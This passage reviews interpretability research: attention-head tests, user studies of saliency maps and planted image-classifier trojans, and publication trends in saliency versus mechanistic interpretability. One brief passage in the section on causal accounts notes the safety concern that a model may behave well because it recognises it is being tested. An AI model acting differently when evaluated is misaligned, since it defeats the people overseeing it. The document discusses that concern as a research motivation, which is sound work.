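The researchers also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. They found no clear sign that the model first worked out the right colour and then compared it with the stated one, and a plot of the attention weights could not have revealed this.

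The method explains the attention score at a position but not the weight, which also depends on the scores at all other positions. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important competing positions by hand. The remainders can hide part of the computation, and the examples do not cover the effect of word order, which many heads rely on.

Other researchers look for a few relevant directions instead of a large dictionary of features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for the low-dimensional signals that a model writes into one token and a head later reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space that queries and keys share into small parts that people can interpret. In large language models, this method found parts for categories of meaning and for binding,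 which links an item to its attributes. It also measures how much of a score the identified features leave unexplained, which helps prevent readers from mistaking one feature for the full explanation.

### From a pattern to a tested claim

Suppose a head in a medical assistant seems to copy the dose of a drug from the prescription into the answer. A researcher can test this in six steps:

1. Write the claim as a prediction that could fail, such as "blocking this head's attention to the dose lowers the logit of the correct number more than blocking its attention to any other number". Choose the size of effect that would count before running the test.
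2. Check the pattern on a few hundred new prompts, using weight times value length so that attention sinks don't dominate. Include prompts with two drugs, or with the prescription at the end.
3. Block the connection from the answer to the dose in this head alone, then in all heads and layers. If only the wider block has an effect, the model uses the dose but does not depend on this head to fetch it.
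4. Ablate the whole head, once with the other heads free to respond and once with their outputs frozen. Do the same with 20 random heads from the same layers.
5. Change the dose in the prompt from 5 to 10 milligrams and save the head's output. Insert that output into a run with the original prompt. If the head carries the dose, the logit of "10" should rise relative to "5".
6. Report the share of prompts on which each prediction held, and limit the claim to what the tests covered. If step 5 succeeds but step 4 shows little loss, the accurate statement is that the head can carry the dose and that the model has other ways of getting it.

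## Whether the explanations help people find faults and predict errors

A saliency map or a generated image can pass technical tests without helping the person looking at it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, such as finding a fault or predicting the model's output, and compare those who see an explanation with those who don't. They need this comparison because people can often do part of the task without an explanation.

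### A horse classifier that relied on a tag

The best-known success is the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes an image by statistics of its local patterns. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were accurate on test photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector model it mainly marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

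Two edits confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that model's decision for "horse" but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that nobody had noticed the tags on the horse photographs for years, and that in the extreme case a single test image can expose such a fault. This works only if the image contains the cue. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, someone who checks the maps of ten random ones has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one photograph in 1,000 contains the cue, the chance is 1 per cent.

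The case had no comparison group, and experts in the method read the maps. It shows that a map can reveal a cue nobody suspected, but not how often this happens. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) used a different heat-map method that also marked the tags, but the method's developers already knew about them.

The same team also missed a fault at first, even though they had looked through maps for all 20 classes. Their neural network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. The researchers found this only with a program called SpRAy, which makes a map for every image in a class and groups similar maps together. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. For horses, SpRAy separated the maps that marked a horse and rider from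 those that marked a tag or the hurdles of a riding course.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

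The first comparison of the maps did not involve users. On tagged hand X-rays, gradient maps from the faulty model, which relied on the tag, had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The normal model's maps scored 0.56, even though that model ignored the tag. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. One likely reason for the small difference is that tags have sharp edges, which many gradient methods mark whether or not the model uses them. When the fault was reliance on a blurred background, no method reliably indicated it.

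They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings:

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
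|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad maps made people more hesitant about the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it (the median rating was 3). Only people who saw concept scores and had received the warning rejected the model. These scores measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that someone has named, such as "stripes", so they can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

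*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But a measurable difference between the explanations of a faulty model and a normal one helps only if a person can recognise it, and that person usually has no normal model for comparison. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the two models' gradient maps for untagged hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37, but the X-rays contained no tag for either map to mark.

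### Predicting the model's answer

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test whether saliency maps help with this. Participants saw five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. Each person saw one kind of map, no map, or a dummy map that marked eye-catching areas without using the model. About 30 people per group passed the screening in each of three tasks:

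- Husky or wolf. The model had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its answers in the experiment were wrong, so knowing about dogs did not help.
- Two plant families, told apart by their leaves. The researchers chose families that people couldn't separate by the leaf's overall shape.
- Kit fox or red fox. An ordinary photograph classifier confused the two in half of the images.

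The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Participants saw | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Dummy map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
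| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves. No method helped with foxes.

A likely reason is that the maps show which part of an image the model relies on, but not what about that part matters. Learning that the model relies on the snow instead of the animal nearly gives away the rule in the first task, but learning that it relies on a fox's ears does not reveal which ear shape means "kit fox". Colin and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. The pattern is strong, but it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

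Scores on the deletion test did not predict which maps would help people, and the relation was weak and, if anything, negative. A developer who chooses a method by its deletion score still has to test it on users.

### Trust in wrong answers

People also use explanations to decide whether to accept a particular answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined this in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. The studies tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. One of these, BagNet, adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heat maps show exactly how it reached each score. The other two compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs.

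In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. People shown Grad-CAM maps for a classifier of bird species accepted 72.4 per cent of its correct answers and 67.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If the classifier were right on 80 of 100 answers, these users would accept about 58 of the 80 correct answers and 13 of the 20 wrong ones. About 81 per cent of the answers they accepted would then be correct, only one percentage point more than if they had accepted every answer.

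Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust a model even when it is wrong. Participants did accept most of the wrong answers, but the study doesn't establish that the maps caused this. They might have accepted just as many without a map, since people often assume a computer is right when they are unsure. Kim and colleagues compared the results with guessing, not with a group that saw no explanation. They didn't include such a group because they had hidden the class names to keep people from relying on what they already knew, and without names or maps participants would have had nothing to judge.

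In a second task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its map, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The maps were therefore almost no help when the classifier was wrong, which is when a user most needs to overrule it.

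Participants still wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it was more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. This preference could lead people to accept more errors if the explanations don't help catch them.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, a large 2021 user study by Nguyen and colleagues found that saliency maps were no more effective than simply showing people similar images from the training data.

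### Finding planted faults

Researchers can plant a fault in a model and check whether people find it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in the photograph classifier ResNet-50. A trojan is a fault that makes a model give a chosen wrong label when an image contains a particular trigger. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley. Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which led to the label "cicada". The trojans lowered accuracy on normal photographs by only 2.9 percentage points.

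One study tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a pasted trigger and measured how well each map matched the trigger's position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. This part of the study had no human participants.

The test of methods that generate inputs had 1,000 participants, 100 for each of nine methods and 100 who saw images from all nine. Each participant chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best single method, participants chose correctly 49 per cent of the time. That method was one of several that search for a patch that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Participants who saw images from all nine methods did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. No method helped people find the style triggers.

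Activation maximization gave mixed results. Olah and colleagues' search in frequency space did little to help people find the triggers, but activation maximization was among the better methods when a small network generated the image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Maximizing the logit of the wrong label worked better than maximizing the hidden neurons that contributed most to that logit.

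Casper and colleagues conclude that generated inputs achieve more than saliency maps with less information. Generated inputs have a clear advantage when the user's images don't contain the trigger, because a map can't mark it. But the study doesn't show that people do better with generated images than with maps, since nobody in it used the maps. A person who sees a smiley on a photograph of a wallet may well become suspicious even if the map marks it only faintly.

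The list of eight options made the job easier than real debugging. A 2024 competition included four secret triggers for which entrants got no such list. They were told the wrong label each trigger caused and that each trigger was an ordinary object, and they could use any method to identify it. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries named all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these entries also set a new record on the original multiple-choice test.

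Tagade and Rumbelow's entry, which used activation maximization, found three of the four. They had noticed that maximizing the logit mostly showed a class's ordinary features, such as the shape of a lawn mower, and hid the spoon that also produced that label. They therefore switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty model with a normal one. One listed the concepts to which the faulty model was more sensitive. A team that adapts a public model can compare its version with the original, but this won't reveal a fault that both share. Subtle faults can be hard to see even when a normal model is available. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compared explanations of normal and faulty models and concluded that the methods tested struggled to detect anomalous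 behaviour.

### Medical images and expert markings

Researchers who study medical images often test whether a saliency map marks the same place as a doctor. Saporta and colleagues made this comparison for chest X-rays in 2022 and found that the maps located disease less accurately than radiologists did. The comparison is relevant if a hospital wants to use the maps to direct doctors to an abnormality, but it does not measure faithfulness, because the model may not use the area that the doctor marked.

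Suppose a doctor outlines a lesion on an X-ray that also has a hospital tag:

| The model uses | The map marks | Overlap with the doctor's outline | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | High | Yes |
| Lesion | Tag | Low | No |
| Tag | Lesion | High | No |
| Tag | Tag | Low | Yes |

Overlap with the lesion indicates that a map is faithful only if the model uses the lesion, and the user is trying to find out whether it does. Overlap also depends on the map's resolution. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, one cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the cell contains a lesion of 16 by 16 pixels, marking the whole cell gives an overlap of only 25 per cent (the shared area divided by the area the two cover together), even though the map points to the right place.

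A map's overlap with the object doesn't predict what users will do either. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident participants were in the answer.

### Newer models

Overlap has since become a training target. Gong and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, and part of the reward is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside a box people have drawn around the relevant region. They treat a high score as a sign of faithful reasoning. The training may well teach the model to use the right region, but a map inside the box is then weaker evidence that it does, because the model was rewarded for producing such maps. To check, a user could alter the region and see whether the answer changes.

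The prediction tests described earlier add little here because Gu and colleagues used a language model in place of people, and Yin and Neubig's ten students gained only slightly from explanations of GPT-2. All the larger user studies above used image classifiers, and none tested attention weights. Their results may not apply to long written answers, where a user must read a separate map for each of hundreds of tokens.

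Maps are also difficult to interpret in clinical speech analysis. Ebraheem and colleagues, whose review found no tests with users, note that maps for sound usually mark a spectrogram, a picture of frequencies over time. A doctor then has to work out which audible event a bright patch represents, such as a tremor on one syllable, which is harder than recognising a tumour on an X-ray. The review also cites a survey of explainable AI in cardiology in which 47 per cent of the studies had not formally evaluated their explanations.

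### Are the displays or the tasks to blame?

Defenders of these methods can reply that people did badly because of how researchers presented the explanations or designed the tasks. The padding cue supports this, because the information was already in the maps and became visible once a program sorted them.

BagNet's answer is always the class whose heat map has the highest total, but participants who saw four of its maps for a bird identified its answer only 50.4 per cent of the time when that answer was correct and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. Printing the total beside each map would have solved this task, but people still would not have known whether the answer was right, which is what they usually need to know.

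Some criticism of the tasks is also fair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for detailed ratings of vague ideas, which vary a lot from person to person, and hides values that the classifiers use. These objections concern the two classifiers that compare images with training patches. They apply less to the Grad-CAM tests, in which people only had to choose the correct answer.

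Poor displays can't explain all the weak results. Colin and colleagues used the same procedure for huskies, leaves and foxes and found clear benefits in the first two tasks, so the failure with foxes is hard to blame on the procedure. The false alarms on tagged X-rays were in the maps themselves, so a clearer display could make the mistake more convincing.

### When explanations have helped

Saliency maps have helped most when the model used something visible outside the object, as with the snow and the horse tag. The user also needs images that contain the cue. Sorting the maps of a whole class makes a recurring cue easier to find, and removing or adding the cue shows whether the model depends on it. Generated inputs have helped when the trigger was a pasted picture or an ordinary object and the user already knew which label was suspect. The evidence that either technique helps is much weaker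 when the cue is blur, style or a small difference in shape.

A team with a different use in mind can run its own test fairly cheaply. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method on one task at about $50, and a Grad-CAM study by Kim and colleagues cost $70. These figures are for crowd workers, so a test with doctors would cost more. One group should see only the model's answers, a second the answers with a dummy map, and a third the answers with the real map. At least half of the model's answers should be wrong, because a group that accepts every answer would otherwise score well.

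## Why research on these techniques has grown slowly

Mixed results like these could easily have slowed research on saliency maps, activation maximization and attention weights, but the publication counts are not enough to show that they did. At large machine learning conferences, the number of papers on saliency has grown about as fast as the number of papers overall, while the number on mechanistic interpretability has grown much faster.

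No bibliometric study appears to count papers on the three techniques as one group, probably because surveys classify the techniques so differently. The closest figures cover categories that are broader than the group or only partly overlap with it.

### Publication counts

Interpretability as a whole was already growing quickly before 2020. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) reports exponential growth in the number of articles between 2000 and 2019, from a search of the Web of Science database for general phrases such as "Explainable Deep Learning". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the same database for later years:

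| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth over two years | Papers added per year by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | 2.1 times | 1,029 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | 7.7 times | 20 |

Mechanistic interpretability grew by the larger factor, but explainable AI added about 50 times as many papers. The factor for mechanistic interpretability is also sensitive to small counting errors because it starts from three papers. If the database had missed three papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2022, the true growth would be from 6 to 23, or 3.8 times. Missing three papers on explainable AI would not visibly change that field's growth factor.

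The database probably missed some papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that much of this research appears on blogs and forums, which these databases don't list, and that some researchers do mechanistic work without calling it that. In medical databases, searching for the phrase alone also returns unrelated papers, because biologists write about mechanistic explanations too.

Conference papers give a larger sample. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The topic grew much faster than the conferences, whose total number of papers rose from 12,121 to 19,800 over the same period, but its share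 was still only about 0.5 per cent in 2025, up from 0.1 per cent in 2023.

Neither search counted saliency separately. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) provide the closest available figures in *Position*. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 18 per cent were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, 19 per cent about mechanistic interpretability, and 31 per cent about concept-based explanations, which included sparse autoencoders. A paper could fall into more than one category.

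Their results cover two successive meetings of each conference, so they can be used to estimate growth. The earlier meetings are NeurIPS 2023, ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024, and the later ones are NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2024 and ICLR 2025. The table gives approximate numbers of papers, calculated from their percentages and the conference totals in Khanbayov and Kurban.

| Papers | Earlier meetings | Later meetings | Change |
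|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 7,343 | 10,376 | +41% |
| Explainability and interpretability | 244 | 370 | +52% |
| Mainly feature attribution or saliency | 44 | 59 | +34% |
| Mainly mechanistic interpretability | 41 | 92 | +124% |

The number of saliency and attribution papers rose to 59, three fewer than if it had grown as fast as the conferences. Their share of explainability papers fell from 18 to 16 per cent. This growth is slow only compared with that of mechanistic interpretability, which started with about the same number of papers and more than doubled.

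These estimates are rough. The language model's answers matched a human reader's in 22 of 25 sampled cases. If it were wrong equally often on every question, it would misjudge about 44 of the 370 later papers on each, far more than the shortfall of three. Moshkovitz and colleagues also selected papers by searching abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", so they could have missed papers whose abstracts mention only "attribution". The rise in mechanistic interpretability is better supported because Khanbayov and Kurban found it by a different method.

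The two studies differ on the size of that field. For 2024, the percentages from Moshkovitz and colleagues imply about 61 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban found only 27 at five, but they kept only a few keywords per paper and so missed research that doesn't use the term prominently. Part of the jump to 100 papers in 2025 may therefore come from researchers adopting a popular label for work they were already doing.

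### New methods, applications and share of the field

"Growth" can mean more methods, more people using the existing ones, or a larger share of the field. The table above measures only numbers and share at three conferences.

The number of new saliency methods is unknown. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77 per cent of explainability papers proposed a new method, but they did not break this figure down by technique. New methods keep appearing, including Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes and Cardoso and colleagues' prompt search, both from 2026.

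Evidence that people use these techniques is easier to find. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people, mostly academics, about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Feature attribution was the most common, with 24 users, while mechanistic interpretability had four. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations helpful may have been more willing to reply. A single survey can't show a trend, but this one shows that a technique can remain in wide use while researchers turn their attention elsewhere.

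Research on these techniques is still relatively common in computer vision. Of the 79 explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues identified at CVPR 2025, 23 per cent were mainly about attribution or saliency and 8 per cent about mechanistic interpretability. At ACL 2025, the corresponding shares were 9 and 27 per cent.

Research is also active on models that combine images with text or other data. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of 55 studies on explaining attention-based models of this kind, found that the number of studies rose rapidly in the last two years it covered. It attributes the increase partly to the spread of these models and partly to general growth in research that builds on existing explanation methods. The review selected studies by the type of model, so its total is better evidence of interest in explaining these models than of the use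 of attention weights as explanations.

Almost a third of the clinical speech analysis studies that Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed used gradient saliency or attention, but the review does not show whether that share is rising or falling.

Whether research has grown slowly also depends on how one classifies each technique. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) groups gradients, occlusion, attention weights, LIME and SHAP under "feature attribution". By that definition, saliency maps and attention weights belong to the class that most people in the survey had used. But LIME and SHAP need no gradients and are popular for tabular data, and the 24 users named 16 different attribution techniques. A count of gradient maps alone would be smaller.

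There is no separate count of papers on activation maximization. Sharkey and colleagues classify the technique as mechanistic interpretability, a field that is growing quickly, even if few of its papers generate an image. It could also be grouped with saliency research, which is growing about as fast as the conferences.

### Failed tests

One explanation for the difference in growth is that the negative results of 2018 and after discouraged researchers from developing new saliency methods. The history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" gives this some support. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), interpretability in 2020 mostly meant saliency maps for image classifiers. Chris Olah, who had led the work on feature visualization, coined the term that year to distinguish saliency methods from circuit analysis, the study of how connected units carry out a computation.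 Scepticism about saliency was growing at the time, so the criticism probably influenced the research of at least one prominent group.

Users seem to have paid less attention to tests of these methods. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 29 per cent of respondents chose their method because rigorous research supported it, and 24 per cent had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test, so a researcher who accepted the results could have kept working on both.

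Criticism of one technique can also increase interest in another. Bastings and Filippova responded to the dispute over attention in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), where they said they hoped the focus would move to input saliency and perhaps to entirely different methods.

Sparse autoencoders will be a useful comparison. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported negative results for them on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority. If failed tests are enough to slow research on a technique, papers on sparse autoencoders should become less common over the next few years. The figures from Moshkovitz and colleagues end too early to show such a decline.

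### Ready-made software

The basic methods may also have matured. A researcher who can compute a Grad-CAM map with an existing library has little reason to invent another method, and may mention the map only briefly in a paper about tumours or road signs. A search of titles and keywords would miss that paper, so the number of papers about saliency could level off while the number containing saliency maps kept rising.

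The reasons people give for choosing a method fit this account. In the survey, 53 per cent mentioned easy implementation or good documentation, and 47 per cent mentioned popularity. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on explaining language-processing systems. They found that people who do not develop such systems tend to choose LIME and SHAP, and they think this is probably because the software is easy to use.

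A mature technique should have agreed instructions for use, and these methods do not. The variety of techniques in the survey suggests that users have not agreed on a standard. Of the 34 respondents, 44 per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation and 26 per cent were unsure how to choose a method's parameters. Convenient software can spread a method before anyone has answered such questions, and may even reduce the pressure to answer them, since it produces a map whatever the settings.

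A proper test of this explanation would count papers that propose saliency methods separately from papers that only use them. If the explanation is right, the number proposing methods should level off while the number only using them keeps rising.

### From image classifiers to language models

Research in general has moved towards language models. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a "language model" keyword up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The 2025 figure was almost a fifth of all papers at the five conferences. Techniques designed for image classifiers would attract a smaller share of research after such a shift even if nobody had criticised them.

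These techniques also suit text less well than images. Calderon and Reichart note that a viewer can immediately grasp a highlighted area of an image. A long answer from a language model requires a separate map for every token, and a search for the prompt that most activates a unit tends to produce gibberish. Language models can also give explanations in words, which an image classifier can't do. Calderon and Reichart found such explanations in nearly half of the papers from outside language-processing research. These explanations may not be faithful, but a reader needs no training to understand them.

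The contrast between CVPR and ACL fits this explanation, and so do the changes at the three general conferences. The table shows the share of explainability papers with applications in computer vision (including models that combine images and text) and the share mainly about attribution or saliency:

| Conference | Vision, earlier | Vision, later | Attribution, earlier | Attribution, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
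| NeurIPS | 58% | 44% | 18% | 11% |
| ICML | 45% | 47% | 24% | 25% |
| ICLR | 38% | 44% | 15% | 15% |

Attribution declined only at NeurIPS, which was also the only conference where the share of vision papers fell. Three conferences are too few to establish a connection, but if the failed tests had been the main cause, attribution would probably have declined at all three. Vision remains part of this research, with applications in 46 per cent of the papers across all six meetings in the table, compared with 26 per cent for text alone.

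This explanation works less well for attention weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the rise of transformers led researchers to study the flow of information inside a model, and how attention plots seemed a natural way to see it. The move to language should therefore have helped research on attention weights, and at first it did. The doubts behind the 2019 dispute explain the slow growth of this research better than a poor fit with the models does.

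### The demand for causal accounts

Many researchers now want to know how a network computes its output, which none of the three techniques shows without further experiments. Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into three lines of research that roughly follow the field's changing aims, and mechanistic interpretability is one of them.

Safety research strengthens this demand. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, and that outputs alone can't rule this out. A saliency map for a harmless answer shows which words influenced that answer, but not whether the model would use a different computation outside the test. Researchers with this concern therefore have good reason to study internal features and intervene on them.

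Most users have other goals. In the survey, 59 per cent wanted to understand patterns in their data, 59 per cent wanted to increase trust, and 53 per cent wanted to debug or improve a model. Calderon and Reichart likewise found that explanations of internal components are rare outside language-processing research. A doctor who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis depended on the lesion or on a hospital tag may need only a saliency map and a test with the tag covered.

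Causal accounts also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, take much more computation and researcher time, and do not automatically make a model easier to control. They also think researchers have largely not tested whether such understanding makes systems safer. The growth in mechanistic papers is therefore good evidence of what researchers want, but not of how well they have achieved it.

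There is also little sign that many researchers have abandoned saliency. Between the earlier and later meetings, attribution gained about 15 papers, while mechanistic interpretability gained about 51. Some people may have switched topics, but most of the extra mechanistic papers probably came from newcomers or researchers in other areas.

### Old calculations under new names

Part of the apparent slowdown comes from labelling, because researchers in mechanistic interpretability now apply the calculations behind saliency maps to hidden units. For example, they use them to quickly estimate the results of activation patching. In activation patching, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain, a researcher replaces an activation inside the network and records how the output changes. The new value often comes from a run on a different prompt. Testing 10,000 units one at a time takes 10,000 forward passes.

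A gradient can estimate all these effects at once:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient of the output with respect to that activation

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when the prompt mentions a dose of 5 milligrams and 3 when it mentions 10 milligrams. If the gradient of the logit for "10" with respect to that activation is 0.4 on the 5-milligram prompt, the estimated effect of inserting the new activation is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. Computing this estimate for every unit takes one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass. The method is gradient times input with a baseline, applied to a hidden unit instead of a pixel.

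Saturation can therefore hide an important unit from the estimate, just as it can hide an important pixel from a gradient map. Researchers can use the estimate to choose the most promising units and then actually patch them, much as they would use a saliency map to choose which parts of an image to cover. Patching only the top units will miss any that saturation has hidden, so it's worth testing a random sample of low-scoring units too.

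Attribution graphs extend the idea to connections between features. Each node is a feature, an input token or an output, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to the next. In a common version, an arrow's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the second feature's gradient with respect to the first, with the attention weights held fixed. An activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 give a strength of 1.5. A saliency map would combine all the paths from a token to the output into one score, whereas the graph keeps them separate and shows the features along them. Researchers still need interventions to confirm that the paths matter, and because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

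Barez and colleagues treat input attribution as a separate family, but they note that the same techniques can also score features at different layers, where they begin to overlap with mechanistic methods. They also warn that doubts about the reliability of these techniques remain. They cite one paper, by Syed and colleagues (2024), as an example of both attribution applied to internal representations and circuit discovery, so a reviewer who had to give it a single label could reasonably choose either.

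The other two techniques have changed roles in a similar way. Researchers use top-activating examples, and sometimes generated images, to label sparse autoencoder features, and they use attention plots to find attention heads to ablate. Barez and colleagues explain that descriptive methods still matter in a field that requires interventions because they often identify what to intervene on. A paper that begins with an attention plot and ends with an ablation will probably count as mechanistic interpretability.

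Absorption can't explain the whole difference in growth. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified papers by their main subject, and many mechanistic papers, such as those on training better sparse autoencoders, have little to do with saliency. Even with a shared formula, finding out which word influenced an answer is a different research question from finding out which features carried that influence.

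A reviewer could estimate how much of the gap in growth comes from relabelling by sorting the same papers twice, first by the label their researchers use and then by what the researchers calculate. Papers that use gradients to score hidden features would move from mechanistic interpretability to attribution in the second count. If the gap narrowed considerably, relabelling would explain much of it. If it hardly changed, the move to language models and the demand for causal accounts would be more likely causes.
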